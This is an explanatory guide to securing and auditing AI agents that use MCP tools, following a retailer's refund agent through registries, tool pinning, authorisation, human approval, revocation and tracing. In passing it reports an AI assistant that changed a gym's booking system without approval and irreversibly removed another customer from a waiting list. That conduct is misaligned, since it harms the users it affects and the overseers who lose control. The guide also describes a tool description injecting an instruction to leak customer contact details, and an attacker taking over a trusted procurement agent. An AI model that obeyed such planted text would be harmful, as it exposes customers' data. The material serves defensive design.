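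Anthropic created MCP and donated it in 2025 to the newly formed Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Model Context Protocol, *21 posts tagged mcp*). The donation was meant to prevent any one vendor from controlling the protocol. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the neutral setting matters more than the number of members, because compatible products need lasting procedures for versions, testing and change. Seven of the eight authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in the protocol's success.

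Under the foundation, maintainers from several companies still decide what goes into MCP. Anyone seeking a change submits a formal proposal. According to the Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate, a proposal for the standard can now become final only once the official test suite includes a matching test. The maintainers must also keep a feature for at least twelve months after they mark it as outdated. The July release broke compatibility with earlier versions, for example by removing sessions, so an auditor needs the protocol version to interpret an old request.

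None of these procedures involves reviewing individual servers. The foundation governs the format the refund provider uses, and the provider decides what its tool does.

### Publishing a server in the MCP Registry

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers. To list its server there, the refund provider writes a file called `server.json`, which gives the server's name, a description, and either the package containing its code or the address of the remote server. For code that users run themselves, the file also includes instructions for starting it.

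A server's name follows a fixed pattern that identifies its owner. A server called `com.example/refunds` belongs to the owner of example.com, and one called `io.github.maria/refunds` belongs to the GitHub user maria. According to the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, publishers prove control of their name through GitHub or through a DNS or HTTP challenge. In a DNS challenge, the publisher adds a particular text record to the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. Only someone who controls the domain can do this.

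This check stops a stranger from publishing under the provider's name, but not from registering a similar domain and publishing a convincing copy there. The retailer therefore has to get the correct domain from a source other than the registry, such as its contract with the provider.

The MCP Registry holds only information about servers. Package registries such as npm, PyPI and Docker Hub host the code, and the MCP Registry relies on them to scan it for security problems. It also relies on downstream catalogues, which copy its entries and can add ratings, reviews or checks. The refund provider offers a remote server, so there may be no public package for npm or PyPI to scan. In that case, any check would have to come from the downstream catalogue, which may not check remote servers.

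*The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, from the Model Context Protocol, tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Under the policy, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. A retailer that finds the refund server in the registry can therefore conclude very little about the server's security.

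When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted but leave the information readable, so an auditor can still look it up months later. Applications may not learn of the deletion right away, because they are supposed to use catalogues instead of the official registry, and the registry's designers expect those catalogues to fetch updates perhaps once an hour. Marking an entry as deleted also doesn't shut the server down, so the refund server would keep answering the retailer's calls.

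The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, when the Model Context Protocol (2025) project warned that it could not guarantee to preserve the data. In July 2026 the registry was still a preview, according to its documentation, and its data could be reset. An auditor may therefore not find an old entry there, so the retailer should keep its own copy of any entry it relied on.

The official registry also excludes servers that only a company's own staff can reach, so the retailer would need a private registry for those. The MCP project publishes an interface that private registries can implement, so the retailer could use the same client software for internal and external tools. The retailer would have to build or buy the private registry, because the maintainers did not design the official registry's code for others to run.

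### Agent Cards and other registries

Agents can also hand work to other agents. The retailer's agent might send a claim for the cracked water tank to the courier company's agent. Many companies use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this, in which each agent describes itself in a file called an Agent Card. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) uses A2A in a design for nuclear licensing and explains that a card gives the agent's identifier, the kinds of work it accepts, the messages it understands and the authentication it requires.

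An Agent Card deliberately leaves out how the agent works, so the courier can keep its model, prompts and tools private. This privacy makes A2A practical between companies, but Xiong and colleagues point out that it also makes it harder to find faults and decide who is liable. If the courier's agent rejects the claim, the retailer's auditor can see the request and the answer but not what happened in between. Xiong and colleagues also list validating Agent Cards at scale as an open problem.

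*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares the MCP Registry and Agent Cards with three other designs. AGNTCY is a directory of signed records spread over many computers. Microsoft Entra Agent ID adds agents to the directory that companies already use to manage employee accounts. The NANDA Index is a short public index that points to signed statements about each agent.

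| Design | Who runs it | What it verifies | How someone can withdraw an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | A community project with backing from Anthropic, GitHub, PulseMCP and Microsoft | The publisher's control of a GitHub account or domain | Maintainers mark the entry as deleted, and the information usually stays readable |
| A2A Agent Card | Each agent's operator, on its own website | The website's certificate; the card itself is a plain file | The operator changes or removes the card, and others notice when they next fetch it |
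| AGNTCY | The operators of many connected directory servers | The signature and fingerprint of each record | A changed record gets a new fingerprint, but copies of the old one can remain |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Microsoft, with each customer's administrators | The agent's identity within the company's directory | Administrators manage the agent's account and its access |
| NANDA Index | A consortium, with planned copies at 15 universities | The signatures on the index record and on statements about the agent | The issuer of a statement can revoke it through a public status list |

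The comparison needs some caution. Several of its authors also designed AGNTCY or NANDA, and the paper ends with their plan to deploy the two together. They compare descriptions of the designs and do not test running systems, so their figure of under a second for a NANDA revocation is a design goal. They also had few technical details about Entra, which Microsoft had only recently announced.

Signatures give NANDA and AGNTCY an advantage over a plain Agent Card because readers can detect altered records. But if an auditing firm signs a statement that the courier's agent handles personal data properly, the signature only shows the retailer who made the statement, not whether it is true. The retailer still has to decide whether to believe the firm.

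Withdrawing an entry also has different effects in these designs. If the courier takes down its Agent Card, new partners can no longer find the agent there, but those who know its address may still be able to call it. Entra's directory is part of the system that controls access, so an administrator can block an agent as well as delist it. For a company that has to stop an agent quickly, controlling access is much more useful than labeling a public entry "deleted".

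Large cloud companies now sell such catalogues as managed services. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026) record general availability on 18 June 2026, with support for version 1.0 of A2A. However, no single registry design has become the standard the way MCP has for calling tools.

### Publisher, version, behaviour and safety

An entry in the MCP Registry is good evidence of who published a server, but not of which version it is, what it does or whether it is safe. A buyer may read it as evidence of all four. Even for the publisher, the entry shows only control of a domain or GitHub account, so an attacker who takes over the provider's account could publish under the provider's name.

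The publisher sets the version number. For a package, it identifies specific code that the retailer can download and keep. But the provider of a remote server can change the code behind the same address without updating the "1.2.0" in the registry, so the number doesn't show which code is running.

The description and hints also come from the publisher. A schema check can confirm that the refund tool accepts an order number and an amount and that its reply has the promised fields, but not that the customer receives exactly that amount. To check that, the retailer has to test the tool, preferably with a test account, and compare the results with the provider's statement.

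A tool's safety depends partly on what else the agent can do. The same refund tool is fairly safe in an agent that can only repay money to the original card and much riskier in one that can also change customers' payment details. Xiong and colleagues make the related point that an agent can learn from a tool's description how to call it, but not whether the company permits the call or whether it is safe in the circumstances. The tool's publisher can't determine for the retailer whether the tool is safe, because the publisher doesn't know which other tools the agent has.

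### Pinning the refund tool

The provider can change the refund tool after the retailer has approved it, so the retailer needs a way to notice. For software that it runs itself, the retailer can pin the version, which means that its systems install only the approved version until someone reviews a newer one. It should also store the package's fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, which is a short value computed from the package's contents. Any change to the contents produces a different value, so the retailer can notice if someone replaces the package but keeps its version number.

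A remote server gives the retailer no package to pin, but it can still take a fingerprint of the tool's definition:

```
approved ← fingerprint of the definition that the reviewer accepted
current  ← fingerprint of the definition that the server just returned
if current ≠ approved:
    withhold the tool from the model and ask a reviewer
log current with every call to the tool
```

Before computing the fingerprint, the software should put the JSON fields in a fixed order and remove meaningless spaces, so that a harmless change in layout doesn't raise an alarm. The retailer should take one fingerprint per tool instead of one for the whole list, because an MCP server may show different tools to users with different permissions. The retailer also has to keep the full text of each definition, since nobody can recover it from the fingerprint.

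A change of units in a tool's definition can let a refund bypass the supervisor check. The approved definition gives the amount in euro cents, so the retailer's policy gate refers any amount above 20,000 to a supervisor. Later, the provider switches to whole euros and changes one line of the schema to "Amount in euros", but keeps the tool's name. The model reads the new line and correctly requests 240 for the coffee machine. The gate still treats amounts as cents, so it processes the request as €2.40 and lets it through. The provider pays the €240 refund, which no supervisor has seen.

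Every part worked as designed, and the call fits the schema. An auditor who has only the call log and today's definition will see a €240 refund without an approval and may suspect that someone turned off the approval gate. If she also has the old definition and the fingerprints of both versions, she can see that the meaning of the number changed. If the harness had compared the fingerprints, it would have withheld the tool, and the refund would have waited for a reviewer.

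Because the description goes into the model's context, a dishonest provider, or an attacker who controls its server, could add a sentence instructing the model to include the customer's address and phone number in every refund request. The harness would detect this change too if it compared fingerprints before showing the new text to the model.

The comparison has to happen whenever the client fetches definitions. A client can ask for a notice when a server's tool list changes, but the specification only recommends that servers send one. Servers can also let clients reuse a list for a period such as five minutes. During that time, the model may work from an old definition while the provider already runs new code. After the change to euros, a request for 24,000 would mean €24,000, and only the provider could stop it, by checking the amount against the order's price.

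Automatic retries can bypass the check as well. If a server rejects a call because the copied headers are missing or wrong, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client fetch the tool list again, look for schema changes and repeat the call. A client that does this without comparing fingerprints accepts a changed definition in the middle of a refund. The retailer should route such retries through the same check and the policy gate.

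A schema can also refer to a second document at another web address. The second document could change while the definition, and therefore its fingerprint, stays the same. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids software from fetching such documents automatically, except through an optional setting. The retailer can avoid the problem by refusing tools with external references when it first reviews them.

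None of these checks detects new code behind an unchanged definition. Suppose the provider introduces a bug that makes the refund tool pay back the full price even when the request is for a partial refund. The name, schema, hints and fingerprint all stay the same. The server may report a new version number in its responses, which is worth logging because an honest provider will usually update it, although a dishonest one can leave it unchanged.

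The retailer could ask the provider for a package to run on the retailer's own machines, where it can pin the code. The package would still call the provider's payment system, which the provider can change. Regular test refunds would find some faults, and the contract could require notice of changes. To catch other faults, the retailer has to compare the amounts in its requests with those on the provider's statement. A €60 request matched to a €240 payment would reveal the bug, but only after the money had been paid.

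However, pinning keeps an old version's security flaws in place until someone approves a new one, and the MCP Registry does not remove servers because of such flaws. A company that pins its tools therefore also needs someone to follow security notices and review updates promptly. Automatic alerts for changed definitions were not yet a standard feature in March 2026, when MCPProxy still listed tracking changes to the hints as planned work. A builder should test change detection by changing one word in a tool's description on a test server and checking whether the harness still offers the tool to the model.

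## Authorising actions: identity, permissions and human approval

A retailer that has pinned its refund tool still has to decide which agents may call it, for whom and up to what amount. This involves authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorisation, which decides what that party may do. For both, the caller presents a credential, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token, which is a piece of data that a server issues as evidence of a permission, usually for a limited time.

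### From the proposed refund to the payment

The third model call in the refund run returns a request to refund 24,000 cents on order 7714. The harness adds the run's identifier, the agent's identity and the name of the employee who started the task. It has to take these from its own records. If the model could fill in the employee's name, a line in the customer's message might lead it to enter a manager's name instead.

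The policy gate then checks the request before anything reaches the payment provider:

- Is the agent still on the retailer's list of active agents?
- May the employee who started the run issue refunds for this order?
- Does the tool's definition match the one that the reviewer approved?
- Is €240 no more than the customer paid, minus any earlier refunds?
- Does the total exceed €200, so that a supervisor has to decide?

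The gate has to repeat these checks for every call. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, illustrates the danger of checking only once with a hypothetical customer support agent that receives broad access at start-up and then relies on stored permission decisions. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the stored decisions to reach account-management functions and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

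Because €240 is above the limit, the gate sends the refund to the supervisor. Her screen should show the order, the refund amount, the price paid, any earlier refunds and the account that will receive the money. The harness should take these from the pending call and the order database. A summary by the model is less reliable, because the model has read the customer's message and may repeat a false statement from it. The supervisor may also want to read that message, which should be marked as the customer's own words.

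When she accepts, the harness stores her decision with a fingerprint of the exact call and repeats the policy check. If the model proposes €250 instead, the fingerprints differ and the harness has to ask for approval again. Otherwise it sends the call with a credential that the provider accepts. The provider pays and returns a refund number, which goes into the record.

### What an approval record has to contain

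The refund needs at least the following fields.

| Field | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The approval, the run and the tool call |
| Exact action | `refund_order` on the provider's server, order 7714, 24,000 cents, fingerprint of the tool's definition |
| Requester | The refund agent, acting for the retailer at the request of a named employee |
| Rule | "Above €200, ask a supervisor", with its version number |
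| Material shown | A copy of the approval screen |
| Approver | The supervisor's account, how she signed in and her role at the time |
| Decision | Accepted or refused, with the time and her reason |
| Validity | One refund, within the next hour |
| Outcome | The provider's refund number, or the reason why nothing ran |

The supervisor's role needs its own entry because she may have changed jobs by the time of the audit. The copy of the screen matters if she later says she never saw the earlier partial refund. The time the screen opened is also worth recording. If a supervisor accepted 60 refunds two seconds apart, she almost certainly didn't read them, although taking longer over each one wouldn't show that she did.

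The service that takes the approval should write this record, since an agent with write access could invent an approval. The six agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person approve any request to delete audit records. In one of their examples, an employee without administrator rights asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

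### Whose credentials the refund call carries

The provider keeps its own log of the refund, and the credential in the call largely determines how useful that log is.

| Credential | Caller in the provider's log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A service account that several programs share | The retailer's payment system | Which program, agent or employee sent the refund |
| The employee's own credentials | The employee | Whether she or the agent acted |
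| Credentials issued to the agent and linked to the employee | The refund agent, acting for the employee | Whether she wanted this particular refund |

A shared service account is the easiest to set up because a developer can copy one key into every program that issues refunds. If the agent pays the wrong customer, the provider can only confirm that someone used the retailer's key. The retailer may be able to identify the run from its own logs, but the provider's log adds little independent evidence.

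When an agent uses an employee's credentials, the log looks more precise but can be more misleading, because it names the employee even if she wasn't involved. *Back to the Future*, by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people commonly give agents their own credentials. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop under her account has the same effect. If it issues a refund, the log entry alone doesn't show whether she requested it, so she can plausibly deny a real request and may have trouble proving that she never made one.

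NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. The six agencies also want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and be listed in a trusted registry, with access denied to any agent whose key is not listed there. With such credentials, the provider's log can show which refunds the agent made and which the employee made.

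None of these arrangements shows the provider that a supervisor approved the payment. The retailer could close this gap by giving the agent no standing permission to issue refunds. After each approval, the approval service would obtain a token that allows one refund of €240 on order 7714 and expires within minutes. The six agencies recommend such "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, which adds detailed permissions of this kind to OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one application act in another without receiving the user's password. The provider would have to support this extension, but a script that bypassed the retailer's gate would then have no token to issue a refund.

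### Why a client name is not proof

Nobody verifies the client name `retailer-agent` in the refund request, so an auditor can use it to sort log entries but not to prove who sent the request.

A valid token is better evidence, though it may not prove identity either. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a server accepts from anyone who presents them. According to NIST, bearer tokens and fixed access keys do not prove identity, and people often leave them unprotected in settings files and logs. Someone who copies the refund agent's token from a log can send requests that the provider cannot distinguish from the agent's.

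Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, makes a stolen token much less useful. The client signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the server accepts the token only with a proof from the matching key. The proof establishes only that software with access to the key sent the request, not whether the retailer's instructions or a line in a customer's message led the model to propose it.

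### Enterprise-Managed Authorization step by step

Employees have usually connected their agents to MCP servers one at a time, each signing in and approving the connection on a consent screen. According to a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), these connections are invisible to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees sign in to their applications. The company may therefore not know which agents can reach which servers. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that administrators should decide centrally which connections to allow.

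Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension of MCP, lets them do so. It became stable on 18 June 2026, according to MCP.Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026). For the refund server, it would work like this:

1. An administrator approves the refund server in the retailer's identity provider and chooses which employees may use it.
2. An employee signs in to the agent's client application through the identity provider. The client receives an ID token, which is signed evidence that she signed in.
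3. The client presents the ID token to the identity provider and asks for access to the refund server.
4. If the retailer's rules allow it, the identity provider signs a short-lived grant. Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion* describes this as a statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server.
5. The client sends the grant to the refund server's authorisation server, which issues access tokens. As Attesto Phoenix's *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)* shows, the client also presents credentials of its own.
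6. The authorisation server checks the grant and the client's credentials and issues an access token, which may cover only some operations.
7. The client calls the refund tool with that access token.

Step 5 establishes the client's identity much more reliably than the name in the request does. A program that copies the name `retailer-agent` still lacks the client's credentials and a grant issued to that client. The identity provider can also log each grant it signs, which gives the auditor a record from outside the harness. But if two agents run in the same client application and share its credentials, the auditor can't use either log to tell them apart.

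The extension controls access to the server but does not decide whether order 7714 should get a €240 refund, so the retailer still needs its policy gate and supervisor. The process starts with an employee signing in, so an agent that runs overnight without a user needs another way to get access. A builder should check whether the server still accepts the old consent screen, because employees could use it to bypass the administrator. The grant is based on an IETF draft that could still change.

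### When a trusted identity leaves a normal-looking log

Good authentication can make misuse harder to notice. The six agencies describe an invented company whose agent handles procurement. To avoid delays, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments.

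Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few rights gets a trusted program to use the program's greater rights. The company's logs look legitimate because the agent did perform the actions under its own identity. An auditor who checks only whether the agent had permission will find nothing wrong.

She has to look for the reason behind each action in another system. At the retailer, every refund should correspond to a customer's complaint in the customer service system. A refund without one is suspicious even if the agent's credentials are valid. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems for such cross-checks. Narrower permissions would also have reduced the damage, because the attacker could use only the rights the agent held.

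The case is a constructed scenario and no measurement supports the recommendations, but the guidance carries some weight because agencies from five countries issued it jointly. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April and CISA (2026), also a US agency, on 1 May. Their partners are the cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put containment and reversibility before efficiency. An agent that pays refunds and reads customers' addresses is hard to fit within that limit.

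NIST has a separate, earlier-stage project on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes to test how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, could identify agents inside a company, limit their access, link them to users and log their actions. The project excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now, so it would cover the retailer's agent but not an unknown customer's shopping agent.

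The paper also seeks public comment on how to tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that neither can later deny it, and how to revoke an agent's keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".) The project plans to produce a practice guide with a worked example, so a builder can't yet claim to comply with a NIST standard for agent identity based on this project.

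### Fixed rules, people and second models

The retailer's €200 limit is a fixed rule, so it always gives the same result for the same request. It takes almost no effort to apply, and an auditor who has the version used at the time can rerun it on that request. But it checks only the facts its author thought to include. If a customer requests a €190 refund for a coffee machine they say never arrived, the rule approves it even when the courier has a signature for the delivery.

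A supervisor could notice the signature, ask for a photo or telephone the customer. She can also take responsibility for an exception. But her time and attention are limited, and she may come to approve requests out of habit.

A second model can read far more requests than she can. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a model makes the permission decisions that would otherwise go to the user. At the retailer, a second model could compare every claim with the courier's records. But if it reads the same customer message as the first model, it could accept the same false statement. Withholding the message would prevent this, but might also remove the facts it needs to judge the claim.

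Auditing a second model is harder than auditing a rule because the model can give different answers to the same input. The record must include the model's version, its full input and its decision. An entry with only "the reviewer model approved" is of little use if the provider has since replaced the model.

The six agencies suggest using all three. They recommend fixed limits that agents cannot override and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. For moderate stakes they want several agents to agree, and for high stakes a person must approve as well. They insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when a person has to approve. The retailer can follow this by letting the second model refuse a refund or refer it to a supervisor, but never waive the €200 rule.

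### How often people accept requests

Most published data on approval behaviour comes from Claude Code, whose users mainly approve file changes and commands. In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans, its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

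A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will accept the other 970, which is also 97%. Anthropic concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them requests known to be dangerous.

Anthropic compared human testers with its classifier, a model that decides which commands to allow or block, according to the blog of Hyrax, a software vendor. Of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

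This is the best evidence here that approval gates can fail through fatigue, but it comes from a company comparing people with its own product. Testers may also take less care than people whose own files are at risk. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and only a serious flaw in the test would reverse the result.

A classifier must also let safe commands through, since one that refused everything would block 100% of dangerous commands. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its session transcripts since mid-May 2026. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier works without getting in the way. The figure alone doesn't show how many of the refused commands were dangerous.

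Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's February 2026 study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), covers interactive use of Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A jc-aiwiki summary puts the share above 40% by the time users reach about 750 sessions.

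Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have changed the setting to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Some have apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise code that a developer can restore, but an interruption comes too late if the provider has already paid a refund.

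In the abstract of *Perceive, Plan, Act, Self-Correct*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Mahdi (2026) claims that planning with self-review and human approval reduces "irreversible-action failures by 73%". The rest of the paper contains no count of such failures, no comparison group and no calculation for the 73% figure.

Its controlled experiment replaced human approvers with a program that had access to the right answers, accepted correct actions and rejected incorrect ones. With the program checking its actions, an agent answered 78.9% of questions correctly on a test of multi-step reasoning, compared with 61.2% for a plain agent loop. Mahdi rightly calls the result an upper bound, and answering questions involves no irreversible actions.

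The paper's comparison of published scores is no better evidence for human approval. It attributes scores of 35.8% on web tasks and 86.5% on general assistant tasks to agents that combine human approval with self-review, but another of its tables assigns the same scores to agents with different designs. The paper therefore shows no basis for the 73% figure, which does not justify an approval gate.

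### Many approvals or a few

Supporters of frequent approval can point to harm that nobody would have predicted from the task. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a case that ABC News reported in August. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved the removal. A prompt before each change might have revealed the removal, whereas a short list of "dangerous" actions could easily have left out changes to waiting lists.

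One reason to ask for fewer approvals is that people's attention is limited. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. NIST compares this problem to attacks in which criminals send someone so many sign-in requests that she eventually accepts one. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully. That is plausible, but users may also reject a plan because they want a different one, which has little to do with safety.

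Suppose the retailer's agent handles 400 refund cases a day and makes four tool calls for each. If every call needed approval, a supervisor would have to review 1,600 calls a day, which would take more than 13 hours at 30 seconds each. If only refunds above €200 needed approval and there were 40 of them, she could spend two minutes on each and finish in 80 minutes.

The evidence favours requiring few approvals, chosen by how much harm an action can do and whether anyone can reverse it. But reducing the number isn't enough, because Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. Shell commands are much harder to judge at a glance than an amount, an order and a list of earlier refunds, which is a good reason to ask the supervisor about the refund rather than the code that sends it.

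Actions that don't require human approval still need narrow permissions, spending limits and logs. The gym's booking system could have refused early reservations and changes to other customers' places, so the outcome would not have depended on a user reading every prompt. The retailer can test its approval step by occasionally sending supervisors a fake refund request that the payment service will never execute. The share of fake requests they refuse is a far better measure of the approval step than the share of ordinary requests they accept.

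### Stopping a run and revoking its credentials

Suppose a supervisor notices that the agent is refunding orders nobody complained about. If she stops the run, the harness exits the loop and stops calling the model. However, a payment request already sent may still go through, a script the agent started earlier may keep running, and the credential remains valid for any program that has a copy.

Revoking the credential makes the payment provider refuse any later request that uses it, whichever program sends the request. The agent may still keep running. It can continue to make requests that the provider refuses, try another route, or send emails with its separate credential for the mail server.

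Revocation can also take time to work because some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether the issuer has withdrawn it. If the agent's token is revoked at 14:00 but expires at 15:00, such a server could accept refunds for another hour. A five-minute token would limit the delay to five minutes. Enterprise-Managed Authorization has the same weakness. Once an administrator removes the employee's access, the identity provider can refuse new grants, but an access token from an earlier grant may work until it expires.

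Shared accounts make people hesitate to revoke access. If the agent uses the same key as the retailer's shop system, revoking it also stops refunds that employees issue by hand. If the agent has its own key, employees can still issue refunds after that key is revoked.

The retailer should revoke the payment credential, stop the run and any programs it started, and cancel pending approvals so that an approval given at 13:55 cannot release a refund when the system restarts. Someone then has to ask the provider about every payment without a final result, because stopping the run and revoking the credential do not return money. If the agent will not run again, the retailer has to revoke its other credentials too. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, warns that agents can retain access if nobody decommissions them promptly.

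For the audit, the retailer needs to record separately when the stop order was given, when the last program ended and when the provider first refused the credential. If a refund went out at 14:03, these times can show whether the provider was still accepting the old credential. If the provider had started refusing it at 14:01, the auditor has to look for a second credential.

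## Recording a run with shared tracing conventions

To match a stop order at 14:00 with a payment at 14:03, an auditor has to combine records from the harness, the approval service and the payment provider. This is slow if each system has its own format. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common one. It defines how software creates spans and sends them to storage, and which names to use for their fields.

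Companies have long used OpenTelemetry to follow web requests through many programs. In May 2026 it reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts it, according to the May edition of Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Datadog sells monitoring software and contributes to the project. Builders can rely on OpenTelemetry's general tracing tools, but its conventions for AI agents are much newer and still changing.

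### Agent, model and tool operations

Two systems can both send valid OpenTelemetry data that is still hard to compare, for instance if one labels a model call `llm_request` and the other `chat`. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, distinguishes moving records between systems from agreeing on what they mean. Semantic conventions deal with meaning by listing agreed names for operations and for the attributes, or fields, of each span.

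The refund run needs three operations from the conventions for generative AI. An `invoke_agent` span covers the agent's work on the task, a `chat` span covers one model call, and an `execute_tool` span covers one tool call. The table shows how strongly the conventions require the main attributes of agent and model spans. It follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood before the project moved them to a new repository in 2026.

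| Level | Attributes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Required | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` | The operation and the model's provider |
| Required under a condition | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `error.type`; for agents also name, identifier and version | The requested model and the conversation, if available; the kind of error, if there was one |
| Recommended | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.response.id`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, token counts | The model that answered, the reply's identifier, why it ended and how long the input and output were |
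| Opt-in | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | What the model received and produced |

Only two attributes are always required, and one of them, the provider's name, can be wrong. Many companies offer their models through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so the recording software may enter `openai` when another company runs the model. OpenTelemetry acknowledges this in its documentation and suggests checking the model names and the server address. The requested and responding models can also differ, because a dated version such as `gpt-4-0613` may answer a request for a general name such as `gpt-4`, and an auditor needs the name of the model that responded.

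Since version 1.41.0, the conventions have required a tool span's name to include the tool's name, as Datadog reported in May. A span called `execute_tool refund_order` identifies the tool but not the refund amount.

### The refund run as ten spans

Every span carries the identifier of its trace, an identifier of its own and that of its parent span. Storage software uses these to rebuild the tree. With invented times, the refund run looks like this:

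```
                                     start      duration
invoke_agent refund-agent             0.0 s      377.0 s
├─ chat example-model                 0.0 s        3.0 s
├─ execute_tool get_order             3.0 s        0.2 s
├─ chat example-model                 3.2 s        2.4 s
├─ execute_tool read_message          5.6 s        0.3 s
├─ chat example-model                 5.9 s        3.1 s
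├─ execute_tool refund_order          9.0 s      361.4 s
├─ chat example-model               370.4 s        4.0 s
├─ execute_tool send_email          374.4 s        0.6 s
└─ chat example-model               375.0 s        2.0 s
```

The refund took just over six minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the supervisor. The tree doesn't show the cause of the delay, so a reader could just as easily blame a slow payment provider. Cloudflare's *Tracing* describes a product that gives approvals their own spans under `invoke_agent`, which would add an eleventh span here. The older conventions define no operation for approvals, so each product chooses its own way to record them.

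The ten spans answer the six audit questions only in part:

| Question | With the default attributes | With prompts, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What task did the agent receive? | No | Yes, from the instructions and the first model call |
| 2. What information did the model have? | No, only its length in tokens | Yes, unless the software shortened the messages |
| 3. What did the agent do? | Partly: which tools ran, when and for how long | Mostly: amounts and results too, and refused requests in the model's output |
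| 4. Which versions did the run use? | Partly: the model, and the agent if the application gives a version | Also the tool definitions, if the operator switches them on, but not the version of the €200 rule |
| 5. Who authorised each action? | No | No |
| 6. Is the record complete? | No | No |

The retailer can add its own attributes for the fourth and fifth questions, such as the employee who started the run, the approval's identifier and the version of the refund rule. Adding them to every span by hand is error-prone. According to Datadog's June edition, a June 2026 change to the OpenTelemetry specification lets software attach an attribute once to a context, and every record created in that context inherits it. The libraries developers use still have to implement this change. Another accepted proposal, from May, would let companies publish their conventions in a form that software can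 check against, so an auditor could look up what `retailer.approval.id` means.

A crash can also lose spans, because software normally sends a span only when its operation ends. If the harness fails a second after the provider receives the refund request, the first five child spans are already in storage, but the `refund_order` and `invoke_agent` spans never arrive. The trace then looks like a run that stopped after its third model call. The "starting" entry in the improved agent loop covers this case, provided the harness writes it to disk immediately instead of adding it to the unfinished span.

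### Status of the conventions

Published accounts disagree about how finished the conventions are. Shah (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* on 22 June that the responsible group had stabilised them that month. If so, a builder could expect the names to stay the same for years.

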